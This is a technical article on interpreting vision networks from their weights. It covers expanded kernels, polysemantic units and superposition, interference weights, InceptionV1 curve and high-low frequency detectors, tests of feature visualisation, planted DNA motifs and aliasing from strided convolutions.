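In the small example, the objective is 2*h*_A + 4*h*_B for the top position and 4*h*_C + 2*h*_D for the bottom. *Visualizing Weights* applies the method to a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cars. The images show car windows for the upper positions and wheels for the lower ones. Without these images, a reader would have to piece that arrangement together from hundreds of kernels.

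At the middle position of the example, the objective is *h*_A + 2*h*_B + 2*h*_C + *h*_D. If A and B respond to windows and C and D to wheels, an image of windows alone may score well, and the search may never show a wheel. Voss and colleagues warn that the method fails this way when one position responds to very different things. Inhibition is also hard to see, because an inhibiting channel can't fall below zero after a ReLU, so the search only has to leave out whatever that channel detects.

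One can also optimise an input for each group of channels that NMF finds. Voss and colleagues did this for six *high-low frequency detectors*, units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These units seem to help find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Two groups, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns, account for much of the units' input weights, and their arrangement differs from unit to unit. The five largest channel contributions to the fine group range from 0.93 to 0.55, so looking only at the strongest channel would miss most of the group.

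### Multiplying weights through several layers

Often the channels just below a unit are hard to interpret, while those a layer further back are clearer. *Expanded weights* connect the unit to the earlier layer directly. If *W*ⱼₖ is the kernel from channel *k* to channel *j*, and *V*ᵢⱼ the kernel from *j* to unit *i*, the expanded kernel is

$$E_{ik}=\sum_j V_{ij}*W_{jk}.$$

Each term is one route from *k* to *i*. Two 3×3 kernels combine into one 5×5 kernel. The formula leaves out any non-linear step between the layers.

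Voss and colleagues compute expanded weights by replacing each non-linear step with the closest linear one, then taking the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the earlier layer. In a linear network, that gradient equals the product of the weights, so they don't have to multiply kernels by hand. The method works on unfamiliar models because it doesn't depend on where or how a network stores its weights.

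Expanded weights are most useful for *bottlenecks*, layers that reduce many channels to a few to save computation. Suppose a 1×1 convolution turns 192 channels into 16 before a 5×5 convolution. A unit after the second convolution has only 16 stored kernels, but each acts on a channel that mixes many signals. Expanding the weights gives 192 kernels whose input channels are easier to label, although each kernel is a mixture of the 16 stored ones. Olah and colleagues expanded the kernels they drew for many InceptionV1 units in this way, and they note that doing so ignores one ReLU.

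In InceptionV1, the unit mixed3b 208 responds to patches that are black and white in the centre. Its strongest inputs are five units that separate black and white from colour, and the kernels connecting them to mixed3b 208 show how the network builds it. The expanded weights also show the combined effect one layer further back, where colour detectors inhibit the unit at the centre.

Across several layers, expanded weights often form smooth shapes that Voss and colleagues liken to electron orbitals but do not interpret. Some of this may come from the architecture, because more routes lead to the centre than to the edges. With two kernels three pixels wide, the number of routes to each position is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. Replacing max pooling with averaging in the calculation also adds blur. Expanding the weights of an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the shape comes from training.

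### When expanded weights cancel

Ignoring the non-linear steps can remove a connection completely. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\operatorname{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

It gives 2 for the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3), and 0 for (2, 2), so it responds to a difference in either direction. But the multiplied weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

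as if neither input affected *f*. The earlier unit that combined two opposite edge detectors had the same problem, which is why its first-layer filters added up to a blank image.

Partial cancellation is harder to notice. If the second ReLU has an outgoing weight of ½ instead of 1, the expanded weights are (½, −½), which look like an ordinary detector for *x*₁ being larger than *x*₂. But for the input (1, 3), these weights give −1, while the real output is +1.

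In InceptionV1, the boundary detector mixed3b 345 responds to boundaries between fine texture and smooth areas, whichever side the texture is on. It does this by combining high-low frequency detectors with opposite orientations. A unit two layers back, conv2d2 89, strongly affects those detectors, exciting some and inhibiting others at the same position. These effects cancel in the expanded weights from conv2d2 89 to the boundary detector, so the connection almost vanishes there.

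*Visualizing Weights* suggests several remedies but doesn't develop them. One is to take the gradient for a particular image, with the ReLUs left in. In the example with equal weights, the input (3, 1) gives the gradient (1, −1), and (1, 3) gives (−1, 1). Another is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between two units, which is 1 for *x*₁. A third is to collect gradients over many images and factorise them, which keeps the separate cases even if they average to zero. All three depend on inputs as well as weights, so they are less simple than reading a kernel.

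Factorising the weights doesn't solve the problem either. For a boundary detector, basic NMF puts fine-to-smooth and smooth-to-fine units in the same group, because both excite it. The network also applies ReLUs to individual channels rather than to groups. If two channels have values of 3 and −3 before the ReLU, their outputs add up to 3, whereas a ReLU applied to their sum would give 0. If every unit has its own groups, a reader following a signal through several layers has to translate the groups back into units at each layer.

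### Units that respond to unrelated things

All these methods become less reliable when a channel has no single label. A *polysemantic unit* responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* describes an InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because the optimised inputs show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct patterns. If a unit that responds to five things connects to another unit that responds to five things, the single kernel between them stands for 25 possible connections.

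Olah and colleagues suggest that such units result from *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. One layer of InceptionV1 has the car unit described above, with windows over wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over units that mainly detect dogs instead of keeping a separate car unit. This saves units, and it causes few errors as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

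Kernels are hard to read when their input units each respond to more than one thing. Suppose three units respond to terriers, poodles and huskies respectively, and all three respond equally to cars. A later unit adds their outputs with weights 1, −½ and −½, then applies a ReLU. A terrier gives 1 and a car gives 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, so the later unit detects terriers and ignores cars. Someone who labelled the three inputs by breed would conclude that poodles count as evidence against terriers. But the poodle unit's negative weight is useful only because it helps cancel the response to cars, which the label omits. For a poodle alone, the weight has no effect after the ReLU, and for a poodle beside a terrier, it wrongly halves the response.

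Choosing the largest weights doesn't avoid the problem. A feature spread evenly over 100 units may have a weight of only 0.1 on each. Together those weights have the same norm as a single weight of 1, but a cut-off of 0.2 would exclude them all. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that units have a long tail of small weights, and they don't know how much of a network's behaviour depends on it.

One response is to use combinations of channels instead of single units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, and Bozoukov used sparse autoencoders to find combinations that each represent one feature. If a feature consists of an amount *dₖ* of each channel *k*, its kernel into a later unit is the sum of the original kernels, each multiplied by its *dₖ*. This gives kernels better labels, but Bozoukov reports features in superposition across layers, which a decomposition of one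 layer can't fully separate.

### Large weights without a useful function

Even perfect labels may not be enough to read a kernel between hidden layers. According to a preliminary note in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, when two layers both hold features in superposition, the weights between those features are in superposition too. This produces *interference weights*, which are useless or harmful connections between features, like the one from poodles to terriers.

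The clearest measurements come from a language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters that Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread). They multiplied its weights together to get about 331 million direct connections between components such as input tokens (pieces of text), learned features and predicted tokens. For individual connections, they estimated how much removing them would change the predictions and whether it would make the predictions better or worse.

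The largest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the prediction of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can therefore only make predictions worse, although other connections usually outweigh it. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful, so size isn't always misleading.

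Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), from a training loss of about 3.33. Removing the same share of connections by size raised the loss much more. But about 48% of a random sample of connections were helpful on average, so tens of millions of connections would remain even in this tiny model. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing better features would help more than finding a better rule for discarding weights.

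A small language model shows that a large weight between two well-labelled features may have no useful function, though it can't show how common such interference is in a convolutional network. The removal test from the noisy-filter example can check whether a kernel has a useful function.

Training can also remove most of the small weights from the start, as Voss and colleagues had hoped. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most weights fixed at zero. They show a complete circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, for closing a quotation with the right mark. However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which small, readable circuits did not always match what the model computed.

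### Splitting a convolutional unit by its incoming weights

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) used a unit's incoming weights to separate its meanings. They examined the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where channel 1660 mattered for two classes, digital clocks and cauliflowers.

For each class, Hesse and colleagues estimated how much every channel in the previous layer contributed to channel 1660 by multiplying the earlier channel's response by the gradient and averaging over training images. The two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47. This was below 0.5, the limit they had set for calling a channel polysemantic, so they split channel 1660.

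Suppose the original channel has a weight of 3 on a channel that matters mainly for clocks, 2 on one that matters mainly for cauliflowers, and 1 on one that matters for both. The method creates three new channels:

| New channel | Clock input | Cauliflower input | Shared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cauliflower | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the first two and subtracting the residual gives back 3, 2 and 1, so the network's output doesn't change.

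Hesse and colleagues applied this to every channel in the layer that met their definition. On validation images of the first class, the matching new channel averaged 114% of the original channel's response and the other new channel averaged −9%. For the second class, the figures were 125% and −21%. These tests used only the two classes that defined each split, so the new channels may still respond to several things in other images.

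The split also improved the optimised inputs. The image for channel 1660 had mixed cauliflower texture with parts of clocks. After the split, each new channel's image showed mostly one of the two, though faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image, possibly because of the shared weights. The method handles two meanings at a time and requires class labels, which makes it less suitable for early layers, where features rarely correspond to classes.

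In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) removed the need for labels. For each of the image positions that activate a unit most strongly, they list the products of the incoming weights and the responses those weights receive. They then cluster these lists, and each cluster becomes a new subunit. A weight that clearly belongs to one cluster goes to that subunit, and any other weight is split equally among the subunits, so the subunits always add up to the original unit.

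The main tests in *DUNE* used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. A score for how similar a unit's top images are to one another rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The sparse autoencoder that did best on this score reached 56.9, with 82.9% accuracy. But *DUNE* covers only linear layers and 1×1 convolutions. In a 3×3 kernel, neighbouring positions may serve different meanings, and the method has no rule for dividing them.

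Other recent work interprets vision transformers directly from their weights. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies SVD to the weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without running any images through it. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses learned replacements for a transformer's layers to extract a graph of connected concepts from weights that are the same for every image. Both papers address the labelling problem but don't explain the spatial pattern inside a convolutional kernel.

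## Have kernels confirmed or corrected what optimised inputs suggest?

Kernels have confirmed what optimised inputs suggested about InceptionV1's curve detectors, the best-studied hidden units, and have shown how the network builds a curve from simpler parts. In other cases they have corrected a detail, such as a colour that wrongly appeared to be part of what a unit detects. But optimisation computes the input from the kernels themselves, so some of this agreement was almost inevitable. Photographs, drawings and data built so that the correct answer is known are stricter tests of what a unit detects.

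### What the optimised inputs suggested

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in layer mixed3b. The optimised input for each unit contained curves at one orientation, with opposite hues on the two sides. Short lines also stuck out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The images still showed curves when the optimisation included a term that rewarded variety, which counts against the units being polysemantic.

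Olah and colleagues argue in *Zoom In* that optimised images establish a causal link, because the search added everything in them to raise the response. This is nearly right, since the search changes the image and measures the effect, which a collection of photographs can't do. But regularisers change pixels too. In the earlier first-layer example, random shifts spread the edge pattern onto pixels that couldn't affect the response because they lay outside the kernel.

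An optimised input also shows only what activates a unit most strongly. A curve detector could respond weakly to things unrelated to curves, and weak responses are far more common than strong ones.

### Photographs and drawn curves

Cammarata and colleagues sampled photographs at every level of response for one unit, mixed3b 379. Before the ReLU, its average value over the dataset is about −200, and its output is positive in only 11% of cases. The strongest responses came from curves like the one in the optimised input, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

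Cammarata then sorted over 800 of these images by hand, without seeing the unit's responses, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. His labels matched the responses well where the unit responded strongly. But strong responses are so rare that most of the images he would have called curves seem to produce a weak response or none. The team attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

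They therefore also weighted each level of response by its contribution to the unit's average output. A response of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 images adds 0.5 to the average, as much as a response of 5 that occurs once in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the output. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that activate the unit. That may be correct, but 45% is a large share to attribute to errors and noise, and the optimised inputs showed no sign of these other responses.

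Many of the photographs that mixed3b 379 responded to most strongly showed clocks, so a reader who relied on them alone might have called it a clock detector. To find out which part of a photograph mattered, the team multiplied each response in the previous layer by its weight into the unit, then optimised an image for that weighted combination. The resulting images traced curves, including faint ones in photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having none.

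This check is not fully independent, because many of the strongest inputs to mixed3b 379 are themselves curve detectors. An image optimised to excite them will tend to contain curves whether or not the photograph does. It would be better to ask a second person to find the faint curves in the untouched photographs.

Drawn curves avoid the problem, because the experimenter knows exactly what is in each image. Some simple drawings raised a unit's response to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and changes of colour or fill made little difference. They responded partially to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. Angles also produced weaker responses than curves, but the response grew as the corner became rounder.

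The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a response by several standard deviations. An optimised input shows only one high point, so it can't show how steeply the response falls around it.

Drawings can mislead too. A unit in the next layer, mixed4a 406, seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues think of it as a detector for tilted circles.

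### How the kernels assemble a curve

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from lines and simpler curve detectors in the layer below. Olah and colleagues drew the expanded 5×5 kernels that connect early curve detectors to later ones. When the two units respond to similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. The later unit responds to a small piece of curve running in the right direction at each point along its curve.

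A small invented kernel shows why the arrangement matters:

```
-1   2  -1
 2  -1   2
-1  -1  -1
```

Suppose the early detector responds with 1 at the top centre and at the two middle sides, forming an arch. The weighted sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the three responses instead lie in a vertical line down the middle, the sum is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. A unit with equal weights everywhere would give the same sum for both arrangements.

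Early detectors with opposing orientations have negative weights along the whole curve, which could explain why mixed3b lacks the echoes found in mixed3a. An echo is what Cammarata and colleagues call a curve detector's weak response to curves turned by 180 degrees. Suppose one early detector gives 10 for its preferred curve and 3 for the opposite one, and a second detector does the reverse. A later unit that subtracts the second from the first gets 10 − 3 = 7 for the first detector's preferred curve and 3 − 10 = −7 for the opposite one, which the ReLU turns into 0.

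The kernels show every direct input to a unit, which no collection of images can do. A second strong cause of the unit's responses would need its own weights, and Olah and colleagues saw no sign of any. They did find many small weights whose role they don't understand. Those could add up, so a second function is less likely but not ruled out. The kernels also explain the unit's weak responses to edges and angles, because parts of those shapes run in the same direction as parts of the curve.

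The kernels have not established what the comb-like lines are for. One proposal is that the lines reflect real objects, such as wheels with spokes or clocks with marks around the rim. Another, based on the wiring, is that they help a curve detector distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture, for which parallel lines nearby should lower its response. If perpendicular lines excite the unit, and parallel lines switch off the detectors for perpendicular ones, then parallel lines can lower the response, but only by removing that excitation. Cammarata and colleagues consider both ideas without favouring either. Here the optimised inputs revealed a preference that a reader might have missed in the kernels, and the kernels provide a possible reason for it.

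### Writing the weights by hand

Someone who understands how a network detects curves should be able to build a curve detector without training one. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*. They wrote a program to set the weights of several layers, following the steps they had read from the trained network. The network combines simple edge filters into lines, lines into early curves, and early curves into full curve detectors.

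They then showed both networks the same drawn curves. The handmade units responded roughly as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations, but were less robust to changes of colour and texture.

This is the strongest evidence in the curve case, because the test could easily have failed. A network built from a convincing description that left out something essential wouldn't work. The result shows that the proposed steps are enough to detect drawn curves, but the difference in colour and texture suggests that the trained network also uses other steps. Comparing the two networks on photographs, especially those behind the unexplained 45% of mixed3b 379's output, would show more of what the description leaves out.

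### High–low frequency detectors

Curve detectors in a vision network would surprise few people, and people easily see what they expect to see. High–low frequency detectors are a useful second case because nobody had predicted them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen such units in mixed3a. Their optimised inputs show the contrast between fine texture and smooth areas even when the optimisation is set to favour varied images.

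In photographs, many of the strongest responses came from a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. The units also responded to texture changes within a single object, such as where a music player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, so they are not specific to the edges of objects. Drawn patterns confirmed that each unit prefers a limited range of orientations, and together the units cover the full circle.

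The optimised input doesn't show where the orientation comes from, because it could look the same whether the network combines earlier units that already have a direction or places two undirected texture detectors side by side. The kernels support the second explanation, because all the detectors combine the same fine and coarse groups of earlier units in different arrangements. One unit detects edges in texture instead of brightness, and each column of its weights resembles the 1, 2, 1 pattern of the Sobel kernel.

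The researchers used drawn textures to check the two groups they had found by factorisation. As expected, one group responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation.

The kernels also corrected what the optimised inputs suggested about colour. The finely textured side of those inputs contained only greens and magentas, as though the units were selective for those colours. The kernel group for fine texture responds only slightly to bright green and magenta. That small preference may have determined the colours of the whole image, because the search repeatedly favours any change that increases the response, even slightly.

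One earlier unit didn't fit the simple account. It detects contrasts in texture and already has a spatial structure, so one would expect a high–low detector to use it along a central stripe, but its weights resemble those of the group for fine texture. The factorisation also used weights with the non-linear steps removed. InceptionV1 has a bottleneck at this point, which may make the two groups unusually clear. But similar groups appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a version of ResNet, so the bottleneck can't be the whole explanation.

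### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors don't cover all orientations equally well, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues noted that *double curve detectors*, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, help fill these gaps.

Gorton looked for the missing orientations in combinations of units. She trained a sparse autoencoder on the responses of mixed3b's 5×5-kernel branch, which contains most of the curve detectors. Some of the combinations it found closely matched known curve detectors. Others responded to drawn curves at those missing orientations, which no single unit strongly preferred.

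Gorton also decomposed the double curve detector mixed3b 359. The autoencoder represented it mainly through two combinations that each responded to a single curve and one that still responded to both. The double-curve combination might have been a failure of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on using many combinations at once. As the penalty grew, the double-curve combination became weaker and the two single-curve ones became stronger. This is expected if the unit carries two separate signals, although such a strong penalty also shapes the result.

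Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. When she later trained autoencoders on all branches of the layer together, even the most concentrated combination had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, so the original analysis had left out parts of some combinations.

Still, the study shows that kernels and optimised inputs share a limit when people apply them one unit at a time. Both can describe mixed3b 359 accurately, and agree perfectly, without revealing that the network represents curves at orientations that have no unit of their own.

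A little trigonometry shows how this can happen. Suppose two values in a layer vary with a curve's orientation θ as cos θ and sin θ. A later unit can use the weights cos φ and sin φ to get

$$\cos\varphi\cos\theta+\sin\varphi\sin\theta=\cos(\theta-\varphi),$$

which is largest when θ = φ. By choosing φ, the network can detect curves at any orientation, although the first layer has only two values.

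In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that something similar happens in InceptionV1. Their method looks for small groups of directions in a layer's responses instead of single directions. One group responded to curves at every orientation. When they rotated a drawn curve, the group's response followed a closed loop, which they broke down into waves. A wave repeating once per full turn accounted for 59% of the variation, one repeating twice for 18%, and one repeating three times for 12%.

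On this view, curve detectors and the combinations found by sparse autoencoders are slices of a single continuous representation, so the number of curve detectors found depends largely on the method. Fel and colleagues call the large number of autoencoder features an artefact. That seems fair for the features but less so for the units, because the network applies a separate ReLU to each unit.

The waves are also weaker evidence than the percentages make them seem. Any response that repeats with rotation is a sum of waves, and most of the variation in a set of broad, overlapping curve detectors would be in the slowest waves. Fel and colleagues found that their result was very different from a random baseline, but a population of ordinary, evenly spaced curve detectors would be a harder comparison.

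### How well do optimised inputs predict responses?

For curves, the optimised inputs gave the right general idea at first glance. In the 2021 paper *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues tested how useful such images are for units in general. Participants saw reference images that produced very high or very low responses in a unit of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

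Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised inputs as references and 92% of the time with photographs, which had been meant as a baseline. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. When they saw only one reference image of each kind, accuracy fell to 65% with optimised inputs and 73% with photographs.

So optimised inputs are informative, but photographs provide more of what this task requires. The task favours photographs somewhat, because the new images were photographs too. It also didn't require identifying which part of an image matters, which is often ambiguous in photographs. For example, Nguyen and colleagues note that a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch could be detecting the bird or the branch. They also warn that the nine photographs with the strongest responses may show only one of several things that activate a unit.

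Optimised inputs can be ambiguous too. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the class "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. The image then shows what the classes share instead of what sets them apart. To address this, Nguyen and colleagues maximise the unit's response relative to the rest of its layer. One could also subtract one unit's incoming weights from the other's, which removes everything the two sets of weights have in common.

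*Don't trust your eyes*, the source of the earlier two-pixel example, raises a more basic doubt about whether optimised inputs explain how a network handles photographs. If they do, optimised inputs and photographs of the same class should produce similar responses as they pass through the network. Geirhos and colleagues compared these responses layer by layer in an ordinary InceptionV1 and found that they differed through much of the network, becoming similar only towards the end. They also showed that someone can alter a network so that its optimised inputs show patterns unrelated to how it normally behaves.

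An invented unit shows how two images can excite the same unit by different routes. It has weights of 2, 1 and 1 on channels A, B and C:

| | Responses of A, B, C | Contributions of A, B, C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 5, 1, 0 | 10, 1, 0 | 11 |
| Optimised input | 2, 8, 9 | 4, 8, 9 | 21 |

The optimised input produces nearly twice the response that the photograph does, but mostly through channels that contribute little to the photograph's response. The channel contributions for the two inputs have a cosine similarity of only 0.38.

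More recent work mostly tries to define the search target more precisely. In 2025, for example, Hesse and colleagues split the clock-and-cauliflower channel. Fel and colleagues optimised a series of images for different points within one group of directions in DINOv3, a vision transformer. The images changed gradually from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, and patches of real photographs from the same regions showed the same change. A single optimised input would have shown only one point in that range. The match is encouraging, but readers have to judge it by eye, as they did with the curve detectors. Borowski and colleagues, by contrast, measured whether images helped people make correct predictions.

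### Would the kernels reveal a misleading image?

There are reasons to expect that kernels would help, although the following is argument and not the result of an experiment.

The theorem in *Don't trust your eyes* applies to someone who has only a unit's best and worst inputs and their scores. Anyone who can also read the weights can tell apart the two functions in the two-pixel example. For a hidden unit, the kernels give a less direct answer, but they allow the comparison in the table above. If an optimised input excites the unit mainly through channels that contribute little to the unit's response to photographs, that is a reason to distrust the image.

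The check requires responses to real images as well as kernels, because the channel with the largest weight is not always the most important. In the table, channel A has the largest weight and happens to matter most for the photograph. If channel B typically gave responses ten times as large, it would matter more than channel A despite its smaller weight.

Deliberate tampering is a harder case. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would reveal any change. Without such a copy, a reader would have to notice a few unusual connections among millions, and someone trying to hide them could keep each weight small.

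Some faults lie outside the kernels. Gorton found that a PyTorch version of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in a normalisation step, which significantly changed the model's behaviour. Drawings of the kernels in the two versions could be identical, but running both on the same photographs would reveal the difference.

### Planted DNA motifs

Genomics allows a cleaner test than InceptionV1, where nobody knows for certain what the units ought to detect. Certain proteins attach to DNA at short, recurring patterns called *motifs*, and researchers can plant known motifs in artificial sequences and check whether a network learns them. Koo and Eddy did this in *Representation Learning of Genomic Sequence Motifs with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019).

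Their networks take DNA as four input channels, one for each base (A, C, G and T). At each position, the channel for the base present is 1 and the others are 0. A first-layer filter therefore has four weights per position, and its response is the sum of its weights for the bases present.

Koo and Eddy varied the amount of max pooling after the first layer. First-layer filters tended to learn parts of motifs when there was little pooling and whole motifs when there was a lot. Both kinds of network could classify the sequences well, so a filter that showed only part of a motif wasn't evidence that the network had failed to learn the whole motif.

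Pooling has this effect because it discards positions. Suppose one filter detects ACG, another detects TGA, and the planted motif is ACGTGA. If pooling covers two positions, the next layer's input still preserves roughly where each half occurred, so that layer can detect whether they are side by side. If it covers 50 positions, the next layer receives almost the same signal from ACGTGA, from TGAACG and from two halves that are 30 bases apart. The simplest solution is then for one first-layer filter to detect the whole motif.

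In a network with little pooling, the first-layer kernels would show the halves of a motif, and an optimised sequence for a deeper unit could show the whole motif. The two would differ because they describe different stages of the same process, so they would complement each other.

Koo and Eddy followed a common practice in genomics instead of drawing the weights directly. They collected the stretches of DNA that strongly activated a filter, lined them up and counted how often each base occurred at each position. The resulting picture depends on the data as well as the filter, although people often speak of it as though it were the filter itself.

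Suppose a filter is twelve bases wide but has non-zero weights only for the first six bases of a twelve-base motif. Each artificial sequence is 200 bases long and contains the motif once. A given six-base pattern appears by chance at one position in 4,096, so it occurs outside the motif in only about 5% of sequences. Nearly every match therefore comes from the motif, and the last six positions of the picture show the correct base about 97% of the time. The picture contains the whole motif, although the filter responds only to the first half.

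If the filter used only three bases, chance matches would outnumber real ones by about three to one, and the correct base would appear at the positions it didn't use only about 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random DNA. The same problem arises when averaging photographs with correlated pixels.

Drawing the weights avoids this problem but can mislead in another way. Each position holds exactly one base, so adding 3 to all four weights there and subtracting 3 from the bias changes nothing. For example, weights of (3, 0, 0, 0) with a bias of 0 give the same response to every sequence as weights of (0, −3, −3, −3) with a bias of 3. When drawn, the first set appears to raise the response for A, and the second appears to lower it for the other three bases. Subtracting the average weight at each position turns both into (2.25, −0.75, −0.75, −0.75).

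An optimised sequence doesn't show how strongly a kernel prefers each base. It has the base with the largest weight at each position, whether that weight is 3 or 0.1, so strong and trivial preferences produce the same letter. The kernel's weights show which letters matter, and these can be compared with the planted motif to check whether they are correct.

### When is agreement evidence?

Every method in these cases depends on the trained weights in some way, including measuring responses to photographs. A second method can confirm or correct the first only if it could still have given a different answer once the first result was known.

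| Comparison | Could they have disagreed? | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer filter and its optimised input under a norm limit | No, unless there is a mistake in the software | The procedure works |
| Kernels labelled with optimised inputs, and the optimised input of the unit they lead to | Only partly, because they share weights, a search method and usually a regulariser | The two readings are consistent |
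| Optimised input and photographs across the whole range of responses | Yes | The unit responds to the pattern in practice |
| Kernels and responses to drawn images | Yes, if the drawings test a prediction made from the kernels | The proposed mechanism predicts behaviour |
| Trained units and units with handwritten weights | Yes | The proposed mechanism is sufficient |
| Filter weights and a planted motif | Yes | The network found the true pattern |

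The second row is the most likely to mislead. If the largest weights into a unit come from early curve detectors, gradient ascent will usually add whatever excites those detectors to the input. Finding curves in both the kernels and the optimised input is then close to making the same observation twice. The arrangement of the weights is better evidence, because a unit could have used early curve detectors regardless of where they were.

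Olah and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which is that someone who understands a set of connections should be able to predict the effect of editing them. For example, if inhibition from opposing curve detectors removes the echoes in mixed3b, setting those negative weights to zero should bring the echoes back, while the response to the preferred curve should stay the same or grow slightly. The optimised input for the preferred curve might barely change, so we could not have made that prediction from it.

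## What faults and side effects of network design have kernels exposed?

InceptionV1 learned its curve detectors from photographs, but other patterns in trained kernels come from design choices, such as how far a kernel moves at each step (stride) or what values it reads beyond the edge of the image (padding). These patterns are mostly properties of a whole layer, so a picture of one unit rarely shows them.

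### AlexNet's missing middle frequencies

Zeiler and Fergus found very fine and very coarse patterns in AlexNet's first-layer filters, with little in between. Their pictures of what second-layer units responded to also contained artefacts, which they attributed to *aliasing*, where a fine pattern looks like a coarse one because it is sampled at points too far apart. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4, so it samples each filter's response only at every fourth pixel.

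*Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) treats a strided convolution as an ordinary convolution followed by downsampling, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a filter's response rises and falls like a cosine as it moves across striped wallpaper. A stride of 4 keeps these values:

| Pixel position | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes repeating every 5 pixels | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
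| Stripes repeating every 20 pixels | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

The next layer receives the same numbers for both wallpapers. The problem is worse for stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, because every sample lands on the same part of the cycle, so the output is 1 everywhere, or 0 everywhere if the image moves by one pixel.

To avoid aliasing at stride *d*, the response must contain almost nothing that repeats more often than once every 2*d* pixels. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) gives this condition in terms of frequency. The limit is 8 pixels for a stride of 4 and 4 pixels for a stride of 2. With a stride of 2, the 5-pixel stripes give 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, 1, which is distinct from the 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81, −1 given by the 20-pixel stripes.

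Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the stride from 4 to 2 and the kernels from 11×11 to 7×7. The new first-layer filters looked more distinctive, fewer of them seemed dead, and the artefacts disappeared from the second-layer pictures. On the ImageNet validation images, the error rates of single networks were:

| Network | Top guess wrong | Right answer not in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Their copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
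| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

This is a clear improvement, but the redesign changed more than the first layer. The second layer's convolutions also had a stride of 2, and the third to fifth layers had full connections where AlexNet had divided them between two processors. Testing a network that differed from AlexNet only in its first layer would have shown how much of the gain came from fixing the fault. Widening the middle layers of the redesigned network, an idea that didn't require visualising filters, then cut the error by another 0.9 points, to 37.5%.

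### What the kernels showed and what the deconvolution showed

The frequency gap was visible in the drawn kernels, but the evidence of aliasing came from a *deconvolutional network*, which runs a trained network in reverse. Zeiler and Fergus put a photograph through the network, chose one response in a layer and set the others in that layer to zero. They then worked back towards the pixels layer by layer. At each pooling step, they returned the value to the position of the original maximum. They applied a ReLU and then the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. The result resembles a small piece of the photograph with the parts that excited the unit emphasised.

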